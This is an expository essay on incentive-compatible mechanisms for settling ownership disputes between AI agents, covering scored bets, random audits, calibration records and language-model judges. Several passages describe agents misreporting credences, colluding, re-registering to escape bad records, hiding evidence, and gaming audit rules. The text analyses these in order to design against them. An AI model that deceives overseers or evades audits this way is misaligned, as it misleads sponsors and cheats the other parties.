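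Two changes solve these problems and turn the fines into a bet between the agents. The agents can pay their fines to each other, so that no money leaves the dispute, and they can set the initial split without using the reports.

### The Even Odds bet

In *Even Odds*, Garrabrant (2014) asks how two people who disagree about a statement should bet on it. In his example, one person gives the statement a 99% probability, the other gives it 67%, and each has $25. If they bet at the average of their stated probabilities, the second person can get better odds by claiming a probability just below 99%. He wants a bet that gives neither person a reason to lie and lets both expect the same profit.

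In the dispute over the bounty, suppose p is greater than q. A puts f units into a pot and B puts in g. A takes the pot if the item was A's, and B takes it otherwise. A expects to gain pg − (1 − p)f, and B expects to gain (1 − q)f − qg. These are equal when f and g are in the ratio m to 1 − m, where m is the average of p and q. Requiring equal expected profits therefore sets the odds of the bet at the linear pool. If the pot holds T units, A stakes mT and expects to gain (p − m)T.

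Honesty then determines the size of the pot. With a fixed T, A would report a number barely above q to lower m, the price at which it bets. The pot must therefore shrink as the reports approach each other. Garrabrant solves a differential equation and finds that it must shrink in exact proportion to the gap between them. The result is easy to check. If A reports r and the pot is 2d(r − q), A's expected gain is

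[p − (r + q)/2] × 2d(r − q) = d[(p − q)² − (r − p)²].

This is highest when r equals p, and a misreport costs A an expected d(r − p)². The constant d is the maximum stake, which an agent has to put up only if the two agents are certain of opposite answers. The stakes are

A: d(p² − q²)

B: d[(1 − q)² − (1 − p)²].

For the two people in Garrabrant's story, these come to $13.28 and $2.72.

If the item was A's, A wins B's stake, which is d times the amount by which B's Brier score exceeds A's. If the item was B's, A loses d(p² − q²), which is again d times the difference between the scores. So the bet pays each agent in proportion to how much its forecast beat the other's. A commenter offered an easy way to remember this: "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap." Suppose d is 50 and the item was A's. A had given this 0.7, so its surprise is 0.3 and it puts in 4.5 units. B had given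 it 0.4, so its surprise is 0.6 and it puts in 18. After the swap, A is ahead by 13.5 units.

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) described this kind of payment ten years earlier. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier score, this is Garrabrant's bet. Other proper scores also reward honest reports, but they don't always give both sides equal expected profits. With the logarithmic score, for example, B would expect slightly more profit than A in the running example.

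### Half each, plus the bet

A settlement needs a division as well as a bet. Since A's initial share can't depend on its report, the simplest choice is to give each agent half of the item and let them bet with it. A then receives

V/2 + d × (B's Brier score − A's Brier score),

and B receives the rest. The bet only moves units between the agents, so the total is always V. No agent can lose more than d, so if d is at most V/2, neither share falls below zero. In the running example with d at 50, A stakes 16.5 of its 50 units and B stakes 13.5. Until the truth comes out, A holds 33.5 units, B holds 36.5, and 30 are in escrow. A ends with 63.5 units if the item was A's and 33.5 if it was not.

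| Settlement | A gets if the item was A's | A gets if it was B's | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half each, plus the bet | 63.5 | 33.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Linear pool, honest reports | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Wait and pay the owner | 100 | 0 | 70 | 60 |

The table calculates each agent's expected payoff from that agent's own credence, which is why some rows add up to more than 100. A could gain 15 units by claiming certainty under the linear pool without scoring, but the same claim lowers its expected payoff by 4.5 units under half-plus-bet.

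The rule also has few alternatives. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) study smooth rules that divide a fixed sum among forecasters once the outcome is known. They require a rule to treat the forecasters alike, to give a forecaster more on average as its report gets closer to the true probability, and to give it less as another's report gets closer. The rule must also allow a forecaster to end with nothing. They prove that exactly one rule meets these conditions, and for two forecasters it is half-plus-bet with d at half the sum. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) drops the requirement about closeness. For two forecasters with equal stakes, any smooth, truthful, budget-balanced rule that treats them alike still comes from some proper scoring rule.

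A serious weakness of half-plus-bet is that it rewards accuracy regardless of who owns the item. Suppose A and B both assign a probability of 0.9 to the item being A's. They have nothing to bet on, so each keeps 50 units, even though both believe A is very probably the owner. If they disagree, A's profit depends on how far apart their probabilities are, not on how strong A's claim is.

The initial division can be unequal as long as the reports don't affect it. With a base rate of 80%, A could start with 80 units and B with 20, provided that d is at most 20. The division can even depend on who turns out to own the item. For example, the owner could get 90 units and the other agent 10, with a maximum stake of 10 on the bet. In the running example, A would end with 92.7 units if the item was A's and 6.7 if it was B's. The owner then gets nearly everything, and both agents still do best by reporting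 honestly.

However, the incentive to be exact is weak. If A states 0.8 instead of 0.7, it loses half a unit on average when d is 50, and a tenth of a unit when d is 10. If a higher report brings A even a small benefit elsewhere, such as a better reputation, A will overstate. The same calculation that gave V/(4k) shows that a benefit of b units for each full unit of probability leads A to overstate by b/(2d).

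### Cheating by scaling up the bet

Many people find the stakes disappointingly small. A commenter who used Garrabrant's method in a betting thread reported that two prominent users gave up the method because the bet was much smaller than they had expected. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* explains how an agent can exploit this disappointment.

Suppose A learns or guesses that B gives a probability of 0.4, and states 0.5 instead of its honest 0.7. The stakes fall to 4.5 units for A and 5.5 for B, and A's expected gain falls from 4.5 units to 2.5, so the lie alone leaves A worse off. A then says the stakes are too small to be worth the trouble and proposes multiplying both by 11/3. If B agrees, A stakes 16.5 units, the same as if it had been honest, but B stakes 20.2 instead of 13.5. A's expected gain is now 9.2 units, about twice what it would have been with an honest report.

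B has no obvious reason to refuse. It still expects to gain 1.8 units from the larger bet by its own credence, and enlarging a favourable bet seems only to improve it. But B would have expected 4.5 units if A had been honest. A moved the odds in its own favour by shading its report, and the small pot was the rule's only protection against that, so scaling the bet up removes the protection.

People easily overlook the size of a bet. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* describes a small poll of 34 people who gave an event an 80% probability. They had to choose between two bets on it, one with better odds, without knowing the amounts. More than half chose the better odds, and only five gave the right answer, which was that they couldn't choose without more information.

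The agents can fix this by setting the maximum stake before either reveals anything about its probability, and then keeping the stakes that the formula gives. If the agents have different budgets, Garrabrant recommends using the lower one as the maximum. For disputes under a standing protocol, d can be a fixed fraction of V, so the agents don't have to negotiate it.

Because users were disappointed, the commenter made another change. He rescaled the bets so that the most a person could have to stake, given his stated probability, equalled his declared maximum. This makes the scale depend on the report, so a person can again gain by shading it. If A's declared maximum is 50 and B can cover its side, A expects 9.2 units from honestly stating 0.7 and 11.1 from stating 0.6.

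A fixed maximum doesn't prevent a second bet. As Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on *Even Odds*, the players can bet again with the money they didn't stake. A player who expects this may misstate its probability in the first bet to get better odds later. A protocol can forbid further bets on the same dispute, but it can't easily stop two agents from betting on it elsewhere.

### Risk and small budgets

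The honesty proofs assume that an agent cares only about its expected score. More precisely, the agent's utility must be linear in the score, as Carvalho and Larson (2012) state in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, consider this assumption reasonable when little money is at stake. For most agents, 16.5 units out of a large balance would be a small enough stake.

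A risk-averse agent moves its report toward the number it expects from the other agent, because the pot shrinks as the two reports get closer. Suppose A's utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, a common model in which halving its wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. If A expects B to report 0.4 and has 1,000 units besides its share of the bounty, it states 0.694. If it has only its share of the bounty, it states about 0.61. The rule still works well when A has the extra 1,000 units, but without them it makes A look much less confident than it is.

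A designer could, in principle, correct for this. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows how to fit a scoring rule to an agent's utility function, but warns that this requires knowing everything that shapes the agent's attitude to uncertainty. Two agents from different developers are unlikely to know this about each other.

Lotteries avoid the problem without requiring that knowledge. The protocol can give A a 63.5% chance of getting all 100 units instead of giving it 63.5 units. Each agent then ends with everything or nothing, so whatever its attitude to risk, it prefers the highest chance of getting everything, provided it weighs probabilities at face value. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) develops lottery versions of such bets, including some that tolerate errors in the record of what happened. However, lotteries make each agent's income vary more, which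 an agent with a nearly empty balance wants to avoid.

Half-plus-bet at least requires no money up front, since the stakes come out of the disputed item. An agent with no money can take part on the same terms as a rich one. At worst it receives nothing, which can happen only if it was certain and wrong while the other agent was certain and right.

A developer can also spoil the incentive to report honestly by ranking agents by how often they outscore their rivals, regardless of the margin. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* finds that forecasters who want to outscore a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1, even under a proper score. The bet avoids this problem because it pays an agent its score minus its rival's, and the agent must report honestly to maximise that difference on average.

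### Adding more agents and larger wagers

Kilgour and Gerchak's rule covers any number of forecasters, so it can handle disputes with three claimants, or with a third agent that has read the logs and can offer an opinion. Lambert and colleagues (2008) prove that a smooth rule without wagers must have Kilgour and Gerchak's form if it is truthful, balances its budget, treats all forecasters alike and never lets one forecaster's improvement help another.

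Agents can exploit equal initial shares if they can register under several names. If A enters a dispute with B under two names, it starts with two thirds of the item instead of half. Entering twice can also increase an agent's winnings from the bets. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, a forecaster with two rivals multiplies its winnings by 4/3 by doing so.

Lambert and colleagues let each participant choose a wager, then pay each one its wager multiplied by the difference between its own score and the wager-weighted average score. A participant therefore gains nothing by splitting its wager on the same forecast among several names. No participant can lose more than its wager. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* relates Kilgour and Gerchak's contest to a betting market in which the forecasters have logarithmic utility.

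A third forecaster can profit without risk. Suppose C knows nothing about the bounty but sees that A has stated 0.7 and B's report implies 0.4. If C states 0.55, its Brier score beats the average of theirs by 0.0225 whoever the owner is. With d at 50, C collects 1.1 units from A and B without contributing any information. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues) shows that the whole family of wagering rules proposed by Lambert and colleagues has this flaw. Simultaneous reports make the profit harder to collect, since C must guess the other two numbers.

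The claimants can use the same opportunity against C. If A and B secretly agree to state 0.55 each, their combined payment rises by 1.1 units whatever the truth is, and C pays for it. Chun and Shachter prove that any group of two or more forecasters who disagree can do this, as long as it doesn't include everyone. Under the Brier score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement. Groups do best by telling the truth only if their members share the same beliefs, although Lambert and colleagues stated the result in 2008 without that condition. Two agents dividing a fixed item between themselves can't profit this way, because there is nobody else to pay them.

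Letting agents choose their wagers also weakens the honesty result. Lambert and colleagues originally assumed that nobody's beliefs change in response to the others' actions. In 2014 they examined agents who do learn from each other, and found a slight bias when the total amount wagered is related to the answer. In one example, a player with no information should state 49% instead of 50%, because a better-informed player bets more in some situations than in others. The bias disappears if the wagers are fixed, as they are in half-plus-bet. Each agent's best report is then its credence at the time, whatever it later learns from the other's report.

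*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) adapts these rules to language models. Under the older rule, a model should bet as much as it can if it estimates that it will beat the average, and nothing otherwise. The new rule compares each model only with the others and charges it a fee that grows with the square of its wager. The best wager is then proportional to how much the model estimates it will outperform the others, and honest forecasts remain best whatever the models learn from each other. The payments no longer balance, so a sponsor has to cover a deficit, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the number of models.

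The experiment tested the mechanism with four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on medical and general questions and on a synthetic forecasting task. Each model learned from its payouts how much to wager, and the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods that train the weights centrally. This shows that models can learn to recognize when they are better informed than others. It doesn't show that the payouts make them honest, because the researchers trained only the wagers and read each forecast directly from the model's output probabilities, so no model could misreport.

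### Both agents expect to gain

In the running example, A and B each expect 54.5 units from an item worth 100, so they can't both be right. The bet creates no value, and each agent likes it only because it believes the other is mistaken.

The decision theorist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Normally, if everyone affected prefers one option, that is a good reason to choose it, but Mongin objected that this reason loses its force when people agree only because they hold incompatible beliefs.

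Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, turn the objection into a test. A trade counts as an improvement only if everyone involved wants it and some single belief would justify it for all of them. Their reason is that when people trade because their beliefs differ, rather than their tastes, at least one of them may be wrong. The bet between A and B fails this test. If both believed the item was A's with probability P, A would expect to gain 30P − 16.5 units and B would expect to lose the same amount. Both would expect to break even at P = 0.55, and one of them would expect to lose at any other value.

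The objection is connected to Aumann's theorem. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) states a related result, the No Betting Theorem. In a model with finitely many possibilities, agents have a common prior if and only if they can never have common knowledge that a bet looks favourable to all of them. If A and B share a prior and each hears that the other is eager to bet, each should take this as a warning, and after enough discussion they would call off the bet. If two agents are still eager to bet after openly sharing their reasoning, they must have started from different priors.

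Later work disputes the test's scope. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test might be too narrow for agents that don't reason with a single set of precise probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that spurious unanimity can arise even when two people accept the same range of possible beliefs. Neither point justifies the bet over the bounty, because both agents state precise probabilities and want the same thing.

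The best reply is that the bet is meant to obtain information, so A and B don't need to be better off for having bet. The bet gives each agent a reason to state its real credence, and someone may find those credences useful. For example, the sponsor can learn which agents judge their own work well, and the agents can use their records to settle later disputes that nobody checks.

This reply is convincing, but it means that a designer judging the bet should ignore the extra 4.5 units each agent expects and still count the risk as a drawback, because A's income now varies by 30 units depending on an event it can't influence. The designer should therefore choose the smallest stake that keeps the reports honest. With d at 5 instead of 50, A would end with 51.35 or 48.35 units, and its best report would still be 0.7. But a misreport would cost it only a tenth as much, so any other benefit from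 overstating would have ten times the effect.

The bet can also be fair without both agents gaining from it. If they agree to the protocol before either has seen any evidence, neither knows who will be better informed in a given dispute. In the running example, if the agents' evidence is independent and the multiplicative pool is correct, P is 0.609 and B pays A about 1.8 units on average. In other disputes the bet will favour B. Over time it transfers money to the agent with the better forecasts, which gives both agents a reason to improve their forecasts.

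### What the bet does in the taxi

In the taxi, Yudkowsky's p is 0.20 and Bostrom's q is 0.85. The formulas still work when p is smaller than q, but the two men switch sides, so each bets that the bill belongs to the other.

With $20 to divide and a maximum stake of $10, Yudkowsky ends with $3.83 if the bill was his and $16.83 if it was Bostrom's. Bostrom ends with about $3.18 if the bill was his. The bill's true owner therefore gets back less than a fifth of it, and the other man keeps the rest. Before they learn whose bill it was, each expects to end with $14.23, although both had been trying to give the bill away.

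The bet still rewards honest reports, but it creates a bad incentive afterwards. If Yudkowsky later remembers putting in the extra bill, telling Bostrom would cost him $13. Similarly, an agent that has bet against its own claim profits by hiding a log that proves the claim. In the bounty dispute, each agent at least has a reason to present the evidence in its own favour.

Paying most of the item's value to the owner removes this incentive. Suppose the owner gets $18 and the other man gets $2, and they also make a bet with a maximum stake of $2. Yudkowsky then ends up with about $16.77 if the bill was his and $3.37 if it was Bostrom's. He still does best by stating his real credence, and he now gains by remembering.

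## What if finding the truth costs more than the claim is worth?

A scored bet pays out only if someone finds out who owned the item. Checking every small dispute would cost more than the items are worth, but without any checks both agents would claim certainty. The sponsor can instead check a few disputes at random. The agents don't know in advance which disputes will be checked, so the possibility of a check affects what they report in every one.

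### Random audits

Suppose the sponsor audits each dispute with probability e, choosing at random after the agents have reported. An audit is a costly check that reveals who owned the item. Under half-plus-bet, the agents divide the item equally and settle the bet only if there is an audit. A's report then affects its payment only in audited disputes, where the Brier score makes honest reporting its best strategy, so honesty is best at any audit rate above zero.

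Rare audits weaken the incentive to report honestly. With a maximum stake of 50 units and an audit rate of 5%, A loses only 0.025 units on average by stating 0.8 instead of 0.7, compared with 0.5 units if every claim is audited. If a higher report also brings A business elsewhere, worth 0.01 units for each percentage point, A overstates by 20 percentage points instead of the one point it would under full auditing.

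The sponsor can restore the incentive by multiplying the stakes by 1/e, where e is the probability of an audit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use this weighting to score agents that compete for a coordinator's attention. The coordinator multiplies each audited agent's score by 1/e and gives unaudited agents zero, so each agent expects the same score as if everyone were checked. The random choice of whom to audit must not depend on the reports or on the true answer.

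At an audit rate of 5%, the maximum stake rises from 50 units to 1,000. In the running example, A then stakes 330 units and B stakes 270 on an item worth 100. After an audit, A has 320 units if the item belonged to A and owes 280 if the item belonged to B.

### Using the reports in unaudited disputes

An equal split ignores what the agents have reported, and at an audit rate of 5% it applies to 95% of disputes. A designer might prefer to use the linear pool in those disputes. In audited disputes, the owner would get the item and each agent would pay a fine of k units multiplied by its Brier score. When every dispute carried such a fine, A overstated by V/(4k). Here the split rewards overstatement with probability 1 − e and the fine punishes it with probability e, so A's best report is

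r = p + (1 − e)V/(4ek).

If e is 0.1 and V is 100, A overstates its probability by 225/k. With k at 100, A would still claim certainty. Limiting the overstatement to 0.05 requires a k of 4,500. A would then state 0.75, and in an audit it would lose 281 units if the item was its own and 2,531 if it was B's.

Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for a coordinator that selects only the most confident agents. If a small exaggeration gets an agent selected, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever the benefit of selection exceeds the weight of the score multiplied by the square of the exaggeration. Their solution includes charging each selected agent the full benefit of its selection. In an ownership dispute, that benefit is a share of the item, so a charge that cancelled it would bring back a division that ignores the reports.

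Applying the 1/e weighting to the division avoids this problem. The agents divide every item by the linear pool. When an audit shows the division was wrong, they correct it by 1/e times the error. In the running example with e at 0.1, A starts with 55 units. If the item was A's, A was 45 units short, so B pays A 450. If the item was B's, A had 55 units too many, so A pays B 550. With its credence of 0.7, A expects the correction to add 0.1 × (0.7 × 450 − 0.3 × 550) = 15 units, for a total of 70.

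If A claims certainty instead, it starts with 70 units, and the correction is +300 or −700. The correction's expected value is zero, so A still expects 70 units. Whatever A reports, and whatever pool the agents use, A expects what it would get if every item went to its owner. The two payments always cancel, so the agents together still receive 100 units. Adding a small scored bet would give them a positive reason to be honest. Accurate reports also benefit both agents by making the corrections smaller.

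### What audits cost

Suppose the agents have 1,000 disputes, each over an item worth 100 units, and an audit costs 300 units. The table assumes that an audited item goes to its owner, and that any audits keep the reports honest enough to split the unaudited items proportionally. With no audits, the agents split each item equally. P is the combined probability for the more likely owner.

| Audit rate | Cost of audits | Units in the wrong hands, P = 0.55 | Units in the wrong hands, P = 0.9 |
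|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 47,025 | 17,100 |
| 100% | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing every dispute costs three times as much as all the items are worth. Auditing 5% of them costs an average of 15 units per dispute, and the benefit depends on how much the agents know. If P is 0.9, the audits prevent 32,900 units from going to the wrong claimant, nearly all of them in disputes that the sponsor never checks. If P is 0.55, they prevent fewer than 3,000, because even honest reports are weak evidence of who the owner is.

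If giving a unit to the wrong agent is as bad as spending a unit on audits, auditing is worthwhile up to a rate of about 11% when P is 0.9, and up to about 0.2% when P is 0.55. This comparison makes auditing look better than it is, since a misplaced unit still benefits somebody. The cheapest protocol uses the lowest audit rate that keeps the agents reporting honestly, but lowering the rate makes the payments after an audit larger, so in practice the limit is how much the agents can afford to lose.

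### Which disputes should the sponsor check?

Agents could game a rule of checking only the most suspicious disputes, though it looks more efficient than drawing lots. If the sponsor audited only when the two claims added up to more than 1.3, agents that knew this would keep the total just below 1.3.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. If a verifier checks mainly the factors that a model calls important, the model can escape scrutiny by calling none important. Spreading 10% of the audits evenly over all the factors made honest reporting better than hiding everything in almost every case tested. Weighting by 1/e also works when the audit rate depends on the reports, because an agent that lowers its chance of an audit raises its stakes in proportion. This holds provided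 that the sponsor uses the rate that applied to each dispute and never sets it to zero.

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) make an audit more likely the higher the claim. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam and the teacher can retest some of them. Any student can take a minimum grade g without a retest. A student who claims a higher grade t is retested with probability (t − g)/(t + x), where x is the largest allowed penalty, and a student caught lying gets −x. A liar's expected grade is therefore g, whatever they claim, so lying gains nothing.

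If g is 0.5 and the only penalty is losing the grade, the teacher must retest 44% of the students who claim 0.9. With a penalty of 1 the rate falls to 21%, and with a penalty of 9 it falls to 4%. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule better balances accurate grades against few retests, if honesty must always be a best policy and honest students must never suffer for it.

This works for facts that an agent knows and an audit can confirm exactly, such as when it sent a request, but not for stated probabilities. When A honestly states 0.7, the item turns out to be B's 30% of the time, so that outcome doesn't show that A lied. Meir and colleagues use proper scoring rules when a check gives only a noisy measure of what the agent knows.

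The sponsor can also adjust its audit rates to the overall mix of reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who can commit in advance to how the audit rate for each possible report will depend on that mix. A sudden rise in claims of 0.99 could then trigger more audits of those claims.

### Running accounts and records

Large payments after rare audits make an agent's income erratic. Suppose all 1,000 disputes are like the running example and P is 0.55, so the bet favours neither agent. If the sponsor audits every dispute with a maximum stake of 50, A's total winnings typically vary by about 470 units either way. With 5% audits and a maximum stake of 1,000, they vary by about 2,100. The variance is 20 times as large, which matches Zhou and colleagues' result that variance grows in proportion to 1/e.

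A running account makes this manageable. Each agent deposits some money, the sponsor adds or subtracts the result of each audit, and the agents settle up from time to time. To cover three times the typical variation, A would need to deposit about 6,300 units, or 6% of the total value in dispute. An agent whose account is nearly empty has little left to lose by exaggerating, so the sponsor should suspend that agent until it deposits more.

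The sponsor can also keep a calibration record, which compares each agent's reports with what the audits found. Large exaggerations show up quickly. If A states 0.9 in 50 audited disputes but owns the item in only about 35 of them, it falls 10 short of the expected 45, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five. But if A states 0.75 when the true rate is 0.70, the expected gap over 50 audits is only 2.5, which is less than the typical effect of chance. Detecting that exaggeration with reasonable confidence takes about 300 audits, which cost 90,000 units.

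An agent can also cheat without hurting its calibration record. Suppose A's credence is 0.6 in a dispute over 1,000 units and 0.8 in a dispute over 10 units, and it states 0.7 in both. Over many such pairs, A owns 70% of the items, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Under the linear pool, A gains 50 units from each exaggeration and loses half a unit from each understatement. A record that weights each result by the value in dispute would expose this, as would a scored bet with stakes proportional to that value.

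A bad record doesn't deter an agent that can register under a new name. Suppose A has a credence of 0.7 in every dispute but claims certainty, gaining 15 units each time under the linear pool. With 5% audits, it is caught claiming an item that wasn't its own in only 1.5% of disputes, so on average it gains about 950 units before it is caught. Abandoning an identity must therefore cost more than 950 units to deter A. The sponsor could require a deposit of that size and keep it when a claim of certainty proves false, or give newcomers worse terms until they build a record. It could also hold the agent's developer responsible for everything its agents do.

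Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish settings by who can enforce such rules. A single organisation can enforce them on all its own agents. Several organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules. The open internet has no central authority, and the report lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. The blockchain standard ERC-8004 provides registries of agents' identities and reputations, but as *RAILS* notes, it doesn't prescribe how to verify what goes into them. *RAILS* proposes a "Clearing Passport", a private record of how each agent's past transactions turned out, which would be used to decide how much risk to accept from that agent in later transactions.

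### Betting on a judge's verdict

The agents can also decide which disputes are worth checking by betting on the result. *Of arguments and wagers* (Paul Christiano, 2020) proposes this for two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree and want to convince a third, Judy. Judy could work out who is right, but it would take more time than she wants to spend. She asks each of them what odds they would accept on a bet that she would side with them after hearing the arguments.

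In the running example, suppose A gives itself a 0.7 probability of winning and B gives itself 0.6. Judy can sell A a ticket for 70 units that pays 100 if she rules for A, and sell B one for 60 that pays 100 if she rules for B. She collects 130 units and pays out 100, so she keeps 30 for her time whichever way she rules. Her pay therefore gives her no reason to favour either side.

If hearing the case costs Judy 300 units, the tickets must pay 1,000, and A and B must put up 700 and 600 units over an item worth 100. Christiano proposes that Judy raise the stakes gradually. As the stakes rise, each agent has more reason to reconsider, and their odds may move closer together. If the odds meet, Judy adopts them as her estimate without hearing the case. If a gap remains when the stakes are high enough to pay her, she hears the case.

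Small bets reveal little about what each side believes, because each will accept a bad bet to win the argument. Christiano remarks that Alice would probably risk 10 cents to win 1 cent if this helped convince Judy, whatever Alice believed. Higher stakes make such bets expensive. They also encourage the two sides to share evidence before betting, since Judy profits from their disagreement and each side would prefer that the other change its mind.

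One commenter objected that the final odds would depend on which side was richer or more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one side is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. Otherwise, Judy can give both sides a budget of "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of her time, and let them bet with those. A side that runs out can't make any more claims. To limit the role of luck, he suggested staking at most 1/√N of the total budget on each of N similar claims, or about 3% for 1,000 claims. Agents with many small disputes could bet with a budget of audits in the same way.

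Another commenter said he wouldn't offer odds of 80 to 1 even if he was 99% sure, because the other side's willingness to bet would suggest that he had made a mistake. The odds may therefore understate each side's initial confidence. The commenter who raised the issue of wealth also worried that two experts could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano agreed that someone has to argue for the truth. Two agents that claim the same item at least want opposite verdicts.

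In this scheme, Alice and Bob bet on what Judy will decide, which can differ from what is true. The same applies to any scored bet that depends on a fallible audit. Suppose the auditor is right 80% of the time, whoever the owner is. If A has a credence of 0.7 in its own claim, it should expect a verdict in its favour with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so under a proper score it states 0.62. If A were certain, it would state 0.8. The sponsor can convert these reports back into credences if it knows the error rate. But if A knows what kinds of evidence mislead the auditor, the conversion will be wrong because A's report will reflect that knowledge. A would also profit from producing such evidence.

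### Who could do the checking?

A system that resembles Christiano's already handles large sums. The prediction market Polymarket sends contested outcomes to UMA, where holders of a digital token decide by majority vote (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) explains that someone first proposes an answer and posts a bond. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Only about 1.5% of proposals go to a vote. Voters whose answer is judged incorrect lose some of their tokens, and because the majority decides what is correct, each voter is in effect betting on how the others will vote.

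For agents, most of the new work in 2026 concerns the records that a judge would need. In June the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, published the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms of a deal before it pays, and the payment carries a cryptographic fingerprint of those terms. Either side can later prove which terms applied. The terms can name a governing law and a way to resolve disputes, so two agents could use them to agree in advance on a splitting rule and an audit rate. The protocol doesn't decide disputes or enforce agreements. Nor does it deal with mistakes by the models, as the association explains in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*

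The association also has an AI arbitrator that produces decisions. Its announcement (2025) said the system would be available from November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. In March 2026 the association (2026) launched a simulator that predicts for one party how such a case might end. Both are designed for disputes between businesses, not for 32-cent payments, but a cheap simulator of this kind could help an agent estimate the probability of a verdict.

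Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, has released part of what an agent court would need. Its *Refund Protocol* is a program that holds a payment in escrow and lets a designated arbiter order a refund. Circle's Arc network has been open to financial institutions since September 2026 (Lucy, 2026, *Circle publicly releases Arc blockchain to institutions*). In October, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a project in which AI jurors and human arbitrators would review agents' disputed work and decide whether to release the payment. He did not present it as a service already available on Arc, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026).

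Other designs are also at an early stage. *RAILS* specifies a panel of programs, models and people that would examine the evidence and give more weight to votes based on stronger kinds of evidence. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft technical standard from September, sets out messages and procedures for contesting a transaction between agents. It starts from the principle that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that anyone fulfilled the contract. GenLayer is building what Unchained calls a court system for agents (*How GenLayer is building a court system for disputes between AI agents*).

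None of these organisations describes a system that divides an item according to the claimants' own probabilities. The verifiers in *RAILS* state how confident they are, but they are judges, not parties to the dispute. In UMA, a party reveals only whether it is confident enough to risk a bond.

### How reliable are language-model judges?

Automated judges could make many more disputes worth checking. Kota cites a language-model system built for UMA that is about 90% accurate and costs about half a cent per question. That is less than 2% of the average x402 payment of 32 cents, so reliability may be a bigger obstacle than cost for such small payments.

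Kota tested panels of three language models on 1,189 prediction-market questions with known answers, giving every model the same search results. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.43% of the time. The vote improved accuracy by only about one percentage point because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. Accuracy varied by subject, from 93% for sports to 58% for questions about companies.

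Letting the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers reduced accuracy to about 76%. Of the questions that both methods answered, only the independent vote was right on 117, and only the discussion was right on 37. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading the others. Claimants have an even stronger motive to persuade, so a model that reads their arguments may judge worse than one that reads only the logs.

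Agents can use an imperfect judge to settle a scored bet. If the judge is right with probability a, whoever the owner is, and the agents can't predict its mistakes, betting on every verdict gives them the same incentive as perfect audits at a rate of (2a − 1)². That rate is 45% for a judge with 83.43% accuracy and 11% for one with 66.8%, the accuracy of the best failure-tracing method in *BLADE*. Cheap, fallible checks of every dispute are therefore an attractive alternative to rare, expensive ones. However, an agent that runs on the same model as the judge may easily predict the judge's mistakes.

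The panel was much more reliable when all three models agreed and were confident. This happened on 47% of the questions, and 97.87% of those answers were correct. Kota would send the rest to human arbitrators, which would cost too much for a small dispute. The agents could instead split the disputed items equally in those cases. Compared with following the vote every time, this would give more units to the wrong party on average, about 27 out of 100 instead of 17. But it would lower the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.14, because fewer owners would lose everything.

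These figures come from questions about public events, where a search can find the answer. A test on real disputes gives more reason for caution. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Ast, George and Dean tested AI models on 99 complaints by customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. Human jurors recruited through Kleros, the dispute-resolution platform that the three help run, had already decided the cases. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. The next version, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. In ten of the other 11, it ruled for the company where Opus 4.7 had ruled for the customer, mainly because it required customers to prove more.

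Changing the version of the model that judges disputes can change an agent's odds of winning even when the evidence stays the same. An agent that was calibrated under the old judge would become overconfident or underconfident under the new one, and its record would no longer show how far to trust its stated probabilities. The agents' terms should name the model and version that will judge their disputes, and the sponsor should keep a separate record for each.

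## What can be done if the truth never comes out?

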